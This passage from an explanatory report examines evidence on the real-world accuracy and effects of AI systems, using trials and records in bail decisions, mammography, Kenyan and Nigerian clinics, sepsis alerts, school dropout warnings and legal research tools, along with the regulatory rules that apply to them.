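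Following the tool alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions, while the difference in mistaken releases was unclear. The judge alone was preferable for anyone who considers unnecessary bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. At lower ratios the data were inconclusive, and the tool alone was not clearly preferable at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, an older language model, and following its decisions would also have led to far more unnecessary bail.

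These results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. The researchers also judge each decision only by what would happen if the defendant were released on a signature bond. If someone would commit a crime with or without cash bail, imposing it counts as correct, even though it wouldn't prevent the crime. But a weak effect wouldn't be unusual. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on AI in criminal courts and found at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

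### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

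Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% less reading by radiologists. But radiologists don't biopsy women whose mammograms look normal, so screening doesn't reveal which cancers it missed. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

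The final results are in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. AusDoc therefore overstated the result in its headline. The researchers set out to show that the rate was at most 20% higher with AI, and they succeeded. That is still useful because the AI group needed far fewer readings.

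The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening detected, counting both those found at screening and the interval cancers as known. Based on the published rates, screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, while the interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93. Since screening found nearly 80 more cancers in the AI group but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards, many of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or some might never have caused harm. In the standard group, a missed cancer of this kind counts as a correct all-clear, so selective labels affect the measured accuracy here too.

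### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do an internship. Its AI Consult tool sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal but does not have to change the decision.

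In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool looked for errors in the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table covers the main study period, and its first two columns are calculated from the published reductions.

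| Type of error | Visits without AI | Visits with AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41) |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18) |

Even with the tool, the reviewers found a treatment error in about half of visits. Two reviewers of the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Random disagreement of this kind would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. A more serious concern is that the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, and fuller notes can make the same care look better. Visits with the tool also took longer (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0), so some of the improvement may come from the extra time.

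Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate ones.

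OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the reviewing doctors and took part in the analysis and reporting. Penda staff and several OpenAI employees are among the authors. The reviewers didn't know about the tool or the study, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have influenced their ratings, but that involvement is still a good reason to want an independent trial.

#### A second trial with patient outcomes

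*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, reports such a trial, funded by the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and harmful errors such as a missed diagnosis.

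Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but 9% of the other. The researchers estimate that the effect of AI was between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

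The trial was designed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients. As in the first study, the notes were better with AI. A panel of Kenyan family doctors was more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate.

### Reviewers who had seen the patient

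A study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, suggests why better notes might not mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers examine patients and write a care plan for each, then revise it after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, then rated both plans without knowing which was which. Each patient yielded a plan with AI and a plan without, so the researchers did not assign patients to different groups.

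The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. This reduces the selective-labels problem, because the researchers would otherwise not find out about malaria cases that a health worker missed by never considering the disease.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after the feedback, and most found it helpful. University doctors who later read the notes preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. It didn't significantly increase the number of cases they would have detected.

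Like any reviewer who has only the notes, the language model can't tell what the health worker failed to ask or record. When the researchers gave it the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The protocol relied on the judgment of the health workers, who were told to adopt only advice they agreed with. They followed about a third of all recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

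### Whether the protocol or the AI explains the results

In Wisconsin, a better protocol would probably have achieved little. The tool's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions and no more accurate. The researchers calculated from their data that the judge should see the recommendations only for people with high scores on every kind of risk. Even that rule would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point. A display that persuaded the judge to agree with the tool more often might have led to more unnecessary bail.

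The protocol seems to have mattered more at Penda. Clinicians had to click a button to use an earlier version of the tool and did so in only about 60% of visits, so Penda made the next version run automatically. In its first month, treatment errors fell by only 4% (the interval ran from an 11% fall to a 3% rise). Clinicians often left the problem behind a red alert unresolved. Managers and colleagues then began coaching them, and Penda showed each clinician how their record on red alerts compared with others'. Over the next seven weeks, the reduction in treatment errors was 13%.

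The model was GPT-4o throughout, so a more capable model can't explain the improvement. But Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its instructions during the first month. The two intervals overlap, and the reduction in errors in ordering tests was slightly smaller after the coaching began. The coaching may well have helped, but this comparison is weaker than the one between randomly assigned clinicians.

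In the second Penda trial, which added no incentives to use the tool, the panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them wholly or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 20% and partly followed another 57%, and the panel considered 72% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. If the panel was right, poor use of the advice was a bigger problem than errors in it. But the panel, like the university doctors in Nigeria, worked from records and may have overrated the advice for the same reason.

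The MASAI protocol avoids some of these difficulties. The AI's score determines how many radiologists read a mammogram, so part of its effect doesn't depend on whether they accept its advice, and at least one radiologist still reads every image. This may be why it worked well, but the software may also be more accurate at its one narrow task than a general model is at advising on every kind of patient. The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from that of marking suspicious areas.

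None of these trials randomly assigned people to different protocols for using the same AI, which Agarwal and colleagues did with online fact-checkers. So the evidence suggests only that the protocol matters most when the advice is good and people neglect it, and that no protocol can help much when the advice adds little to what people already know.

### Applying a result to another site or model

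A randomised trial can establish that access to an AI caused an effect at particular sites, with particular staff and a particular version of the system. One could predict the effect elsewhere by reweighting the trial's results to match the mix of cases there, as with accuracy figures from an ordinary test. Suppose an AI prevents 8 errors per 100 visits for fever and 2 per 100 other visits. At a trial clinic where 60% of visits are for fever, it prevents 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 errors per 100 visits. At a clinic where 20% are for fever, it should prevent 3.2. This assumes that the effect on each type of visit is the same at both clinics, which requires similar staff, records and responses to the AI's advice.

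The tool could help more or less depending on the staff who use it. Agweyu and colleagues note that Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so the tool might help more at clinics with lower standards. But the health workers in Kano had much to improve, and the feedback they received didn't bring their plans closer to the doctors'. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that skill at a task helps people judge when to trust an AI.

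The trial's results also may not apply to a new version of the AI. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the MASAI software as Transpara version 1.7.0. The women had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, and the final results came out in 2026. A later version could be better at ranking mammograms by risk and still do worse under the same protocol. For example, if it gave fewer women a score of 10, a second radiologist would read fewer mammograms, and the screening programme might miss more cancers until someone adjusted the threshold.

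Researchers can apply the method from the Wisconsin trial to any system whose recommendations they can compute for the old cases, as they did with Llama 3. Applying it to a current model would give a range for how the model's accuracy compares with the judge's. But finding out whether the model's recommendations would improve the judge's decisions would take a new trial, because the judge never saw those recommendations.

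## Records of systems in use in hospitals, schools and finance

Many AI systems go into use without a randomised trial, but their records let people compare predictions with what later happened, often for hundreds of thousands of cases. These records can show whether the accuracy a developer claimed holds elsewhere, differs between groups or changes over time. They are much less useful for estimating what would have happened without the system.

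### A sepsis model that fell short of its claims

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often find it hard to recognize sepsis early. In 2018, the US software company Epic Systems released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score for each hospital patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model had a 76% to 83% chance of rating a patient with sepsis above one without it. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan checked this against records of 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found a 63% chance, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

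Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so an alert was right 12% of the time. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two thirds of the total. It flagged only 183 stays in which a patient with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time, the cases where an alert could have helped most.

The two ranking scores differ largely because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic counted every case that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary. It dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by picking up signs that clinicians already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh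 said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model and found an average ranking score of 65%. Almost all the variation was due to real differences between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites scores ranging from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%, the top of Epic's range. So a hospital could not have worked out its own score from Epic's figures or another hospital's.

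### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data on their own past patients. It reported ranking scores of 83% to 86% at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 visits to four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it. This time the claim held up fairly well:

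| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Ranking score | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Alert threshold that detects 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version, which ran in the background on the same patients, had ranking scores of 65% to 84%. Each hospital still needs its own test, as the thresholds in the third row show. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have missed many more of Michigan's cases.

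The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as undetected would reduce the share of cases detected there from 60% to about 42%.

Alerts are also less accurate at predicting sepsis in the next few hours than the table suggests, because the table counts an alert as right if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. When Wong and colleagues counted only sepsis that followed within four hours, 2% to 4% of high scores were right. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

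In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. The ranking score was 85%, 89% or 94%, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

Accuracy also differed between groups of patients. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, the ranking score was 89% overall but 75% among patients admitted through the emergency department. In over two thirds of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. The overall score is therefore based largely on comparing patients who had sepsis with people well enough to go home, which is easier than the comparisons a ward doctor needs.

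Evidence of this kind doesn't necessarily change what hospitals use. Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

Neither study of the new version tested whether its alerts save lives. Comparing a hospital's death rates before and after it installed the model can mislead. Suppose 120 of 1,000 sepsis patients die in the year before installation. The next year, alerts lead doctors to diagnose 200 more patients, whose mild cases would have cleared up anyway, and again 120 patients die. The death rate among sepsis patients falls from 12% to 10%, although the model has saved nobody.

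### Drift, and alerts that alter the ground truth

A system's accuracy can drift after deployment as patients, staff or record-keeping change. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the weekly ranking score, but their study lasted less than six months. A hospital would have to keep checking to detect slower changes, or sudden ones such as an epidemic.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counts alerts before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. This is an easy check that doesn't require confirmed diagnoses, but a rise in alerts doesn't show whether more patients have sepsis or a new illness resembles it.

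Alerts can change which patients are counted as having sepsis. In 2026, Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ failure and clinicians suspected an infection, meaning they took a culture and gave antibiotics. A model might flag 100 patients, of whom 20 would have met this definition without an alert. If the alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 10 others with signs of organ failure, the records will show 30 correct alerts. Some of those 10 may have had infections that doctors would otherwise have missed, but others may have had no infection.

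Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals switched to the new version, which suggests that its alerts had little effect on how often doctors recorded sepsis. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, so the rates before and after the switch could both be too high. A silent test, in which doctors don't see the alerts, avoids this problem but can't show how doctors respond to them.

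### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System for its public schools. Each year, it estimated the chance that each middle-school student would graduate from high school on time, using over 40 facts such as test scores, family income and the size of the school. It labelled each student as low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the system's predictions with the outcomes of about 215,000 students.

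The labels separated students well. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk ones. The ranking score was 80%, lower than the 86% in an early estimate but much better than guessing. This is consistent with the poor predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge, because a system can rank students well and still be unable to predict which of them will drop out, as when most of the students it labels high-risk graduate.

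The scores were also too pessimistic for everyone, but more so for White students, which distorted the ranking. At an actual graduation rate of 80%, White students had a score of about 35% and non-White students about 60%. A school that worked through its list from the lowest score up would have reached White students before non-White students who were equally likely to drop out. The scores for non-White students were closer to their actual graduation rates, so comparing calibration alone would have suggested that the system served them better.

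Perdomo and colleagues estimated whether the labels helped by comparing students just below the system's strict cut-off, who received the high-risk label, with almost identical students just above it, who received the moderate-risk one. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, is similar to a small randomised experiment. Among 1,888 students close to the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6.

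The label may therefore have had no effect or helped a lot. The estimate also applies only to students near the cut-off and compares one label with another, so it doesn't show what Wisconsin's graduation rate would have been if the state had never built the system.

### Why an accurate prediction may not improve a decision

A warning can raise graduation rates only if someone acts on it and the action works. Around two thirds of districts logged on to see the scores in a given year. The state recommended that schools start with high-risk students, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it didn't prescribe what to do for them, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did. So if the labels had little effect, the records can't show whether schools ignored them, had no money for tutors or chose help that didn't work.

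A prediction also adds little if people could have made nearly the same decision without it. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the facts about each student and another only on facts about the school and district, such as average test scores and local incomes. They then compared the 11% of students whom each model ranked most at risk, which was about the share that the state's system labeled high-risk. Among the students selected by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected by the school-level model.

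The full model was more accurate, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the added accuracy wouldn't have led to more graduates. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so 11% is about 7,150. If extra help raises each of these students' chances of graduating by five percentage points, it produces about 358 more graduates whichever model chooses the students. Under either model, almost none of the students chosen are so likely to graduate anyway that the help would be wasted.

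This conclusion assumes that the help raises the graduation rate by the same number of percentage points in both groups. If it prevented one in eight dropouts, the rate would rise by 4.9 points among students chosen by the full model and 4 points among those chosen by the school-level model. That would mean about 349 extra graduates compared with 286, making the more accurate model noticeably better. But the school-level model could also be the better one, because the students it chose had better attendance and test scores and might have needed less help to graduate.

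The school-level model also overlooks struggling students at good schools, but it points to remedies that no individual score would suggest, such as smaller classes. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and finding those schools doesn't require machine learning. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding help that works, not finding the students who need it. They warn that this may not hold in places that are less segregated or otherwise very different, such as New York City.

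### Forecasts that change what they predict

If Wisconsin's warnings had led every flagged student to graduate, the predictions would have looked wrong. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term "performative prediction" for cases where making a prediction can change reality. One of its examples is an app that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested.

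For a numerical example, take 100 students who each have a 60% chance of graduating without help. Their school gives more tutoring to students with worse forecasts, and the tutoring raises their chance of graduating by half the forecast risk of failure. If the forecast chance of graduating is *f*, the actual chance is

60% + ½(100% − *f*).

The first forecast is 60%, which is right for students who get no tutoring. But it leads the school to provide a lot of tutoring, so 80 of the 100 graduate and the forecast looks 20 points too low. The developers retrain the system on these results, and it forecasts 80% for the next 100 similar students. The school now provides less tutoring, and 70 graduate. If this cycle continues, the number of graduates goes to 75, then 72 or 73, and settles at about 73, where the forecast matches the outcome.

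The final forecast is accurate, but seven fewer students graduate than under the first one. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions affect them, but that such predictions are often undesirable. A system's accuracy in the records therefore doesn't show whether it does good or harm.

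Forecasts can also cause the outcome they predict. Suppose a bank charges more interest when it forecasts a higher risk of default, and the extra interest makes default more likely. Borrowers with a 5% chance of default at the normal rate might have a 10% chance at the higher one. If the bank forecasts 10% and therefore charges them the higher rate, the forecast will look calibrated in its records, even though the higher rate caused half of the defaults.

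To find out what would have happened without the forecast, researchers usually have to withhold it, or the action it triggers, from some people at random. A sharp cut-off like Wisconsin's can sometimes replace random withholding, but only for people near the cut-off.

### Credit scores for people with thin files

A person with few past loans or payments on record has what lenders call a thin file. Lenders can't predict this person's behaviour as accurately as that of someone with a long record, and a better algorithm can only partly make up for the missing data.

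Imagine that 90% of applicants are careful and miss 2% of their payments at random, while the other 10% are risky and miss 20%. A lender that knows these rates can use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that an applicant is risky:

| Payments on record | None missed | One missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7% | 42.5% |
| 36 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

After three on-time payments, the chance that the applicant is risky has fallen only from 10% to 5.7%. After 36, the lender can be almost certain that the applicant is careful. No method can do better with these records, and a similar limit applies to the predictions about prisoners described earlier.

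Errors also matter far more when there is little data. If a clerk wrongly records one payment as missed, the applicant with the long file is hardly affected, but the chance that the applicant with the thin file is risky appears to rise from 5.7% to 42.5%. The lender will probably refuse the loan. It then never learns whether the applicant would have repaid (an instance of selective labels), and the applicant loses a chance to build a longer record.

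A lender could raise the limit on how accurate its predictions can be by collecting other evidence, such as rent payments. It should also measure accuracy separately for people with little credit history, because its predictions for them could be poor even if overall accuracy is high.

### Testing a language model on a past it has read about

Investors often evaluate a trading method with a back-test, which calculates how it would have performed on past data. For the test to be fair, the method must use only information that was available at the time. A language model can break this rule even if the tester gives it only old news, because its training data may include later events. For example, a model trained on text from 2021 could "predict" the March 2020 collapse in airline shares from an article written in January 2020.

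Even occasional recall can make a useless method look profitable. Suppose a model remembers whether a share rose or fell in 20% of cases and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy in the back-test will be

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%.

For future share prices it will be 50%. Removing names and dates from the articles makes recall harder, but the model may still recognise the events. Removing them also discards information the model could legitimately have used.

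A safer test uses only events from after the model's training data ends, but there may be too few of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring accuracy to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 independent forecasts. At one forecast per trading day, collecting them would take more than 18 years, and by then the model would be out of date. Forecasting many shares each day would be faster, but their prices tend to move together, so the forecasts wouldn't be independent.

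### What regulators ask for

In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The new version, published by the Federal Reserve as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under it, banks should match their precautions to the size and complexity of their operations and the risks their models pose. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the core elements still include developing models soundly, validating them and monitoring them in use.

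The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models. It therefore applies to a conventional credit-scoring model but not to a language model that advises loan officers. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including the kinds the guidance excludes.

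The banking regulators' revised guidance on model risk management sets no minimum accuracy and isn't binding. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators as saying it contains no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". Regulators can still act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

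The EU's AI Act, by contrast, makes accuracy a legal duty for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Besides the duty described earlier to state a system's accuracy in its instructions, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy that stays consistent throughout the system's life. It sets no figure, presumably because no single figure would suit both credit scores and medical scans. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later predictions.

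These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Like the rule on instructions, Article 15 doesn't cover the decisions people make with the system. A system that accurately predicts which students will drop out could therefore comply, even if no school knows how to help them.

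## Checking outputs one at a time

Trials and records show how often a system is right over many cases. A person can also check a single output and use it only if it passes. For example, a lawyer who asks an AI for precedents can look up each case before citing it. If the check is good enough, she doesn't need to know in advance how often the AI is wrong.

Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *d* the chance that the check catches a wrong output, and *f* the chance that it rejects a right one. The share of accepted outputs that are right is

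*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)].

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the check rejects 5% of correct outputs. Of 1,000 outputs, 900 are correct, and the check accepts 855 of them. If the check catches 60% of wrong outputs, it also accepts 40 of the 100 wrong ones, so about 95.5% of accepted outputs are correct. If it catches 95%, it accepts only 5 wrong outputs, and about 99.4% of accepted outputs are correct. In both cases, the check rejects 45 correct outputs, and someone has to redo that work or do without it.

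The better the check, the less the AI's own accuracy matters. If an AI were right only half the time, the same two checks would give accuracies of 70% and 95%, and a check that caught 99.9% of wrong outputs would give about 99.9%. But a check that rejects right and wrong outputs equally often doesn't improve accuracy, however strict it is.

### Measuring the check

The catch rate *d* is itself an accuracy, so someone has to measure it, and this gets harder as the AI improves because there are fewer wrong outputs to test the check on. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a thousand outputs include about 100 wrong ones, which leaves a margin of error of nearly 14 percentage points for the catch rate. If it is right 99% of the time, a thousand outputs include only about 10 wrong ones. Researchers can plant errors, though these may be easier to spot than the AI's own.

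The catch rate also falls when the checker and the AI share a source of error. Suppose an AI answers questions with four options, and a second AI acts as the checker, rejecting any answer that differs from its own. Each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the checker agrees with about 3% of the wrong answers, and 99.6% of accepted answers are right.

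Now suppose the checker is wrong on half of the questions the first AI gets wrong, and that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, roughly the rate that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found. The checker then misses 30% of the first AI's errors, and 96.6% of accepted answers are right. The checker is as accurate overall as before, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong is about eight times as high.

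In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit in New York, two lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, when the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions that ChatGPT had also made up.

### Explanations that make an answer checkable

An explanation can make an AI's answer easier to check, but most explanations don't. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that this is why explanations so rarely lead to complementarity, where a person and an AI together perform better than either would alone. In their view, an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer.

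The main example is an AI that says whether a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the route, she can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. For many problems in computer science, too, finding a solution can take an enormous amount of time but checking a proposed one is fast. The maze check can confirm that a route exists but can't rule one out, because if the drawn route crosses a wall, there may still be another that doesn't.

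An AI that judges whether a film review is positive might also highlight the phrases that influenced it most. Those phrases might be praise for the special effects in a review that later calls the film terrible. They show what the AI relied on, but the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the AI is right.

Even a very inaccurate AI is useful if its user can check each answer perfectly. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly, helped by an AI that classifies only 10% correctly. The AI's explanations always let her tell whether its answer is right. She accepts the answer when it is right and otherwise uses her own, so her accuracy is 10% + 0.9 × 80% = 82%.

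The paper lists 29 results from earlier experiments as evidence. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in each of those, people working with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in three of the other 24 results, but in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than both.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the tasks also differed. The successes included mazes and trivia questions, while many of the failures involved predicting things like reoffending, which depends partly on chance. The type of task could therefore explain some of the difference. A cleaner test would keep the task the same and change only the explanation. Fok and Weld suggest asking people which of three exits from a maze is nearest.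 They conjecture, without testing it, that drawing the route to one exit wouldn't help, but drawing the shortest routes to all three would.

A later meta-analysis, by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2026, found that people gained more from AI when it explained its advice. This is weaker evidence against Fok and Weld's theory than it seems, because they accept that an explanation can raise accuracy by persuading people to follow a good AI more often. A better counterexample would be an explanation that people couldn't use to verify the answer but that still made them more accurate than either they or the AI would be alone.

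### How often legal research tools are wrong

Law seems well suited to checking, because lawyers are supposed to support each claim with a source that anyone can read. Legal publishers sell AI tools that search a database of real cases and statutes, then have a language model write an answer from the results. One publisher, LexisNexis, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

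In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three of these tools and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it stated something false or was "misgrounded", meaning it cited a source that didn't support the claim. They graded refusals and correct answers without sources as incomplete.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
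|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the case in which the state's highest court had struck it down. The links worked, so a lawyer who only checked that the cases existed would have accepted both answers.

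These rates depend on the questions, and Magesh and colleagues designed some of theirs to test known weaknesses, for example by including a false assumption. The publishers have also changed their tools since then. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI tended to err the other way, finding only 29% of the existing provisions. The two tests involve different tasks, so they don't show whether the tools have improved.

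A research tool called STARA, which some of the same researchers had developed, scored 83%. The researchers checked its apparent errors and found that many were correct answers missing from the answer key, which government lawyers take over six months to compile. After corrections, STARA's score rose to 92%. The researchers made no such corrections for the two commercial tools, so those tools' scores may be somewhat too low.

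A lawyer who checks an AI by doing the research again can also make mistakes. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 research questions. According to Xira, the lawyers' accuracy averaged 71%, and the products scored between 79% and 81%. Suppose a lawyer with 71% accuracy answers yes-or-no questions herself and accepts an AI's answer only when it matches hers. If the AI is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, about 91% of the accepted answers will be right. But she will reject 37% of the AI's answers, most of which will be right. Reading the source that the AI cites should be a better check than repeating the research, if the source settles the question.

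### Invented citations in court

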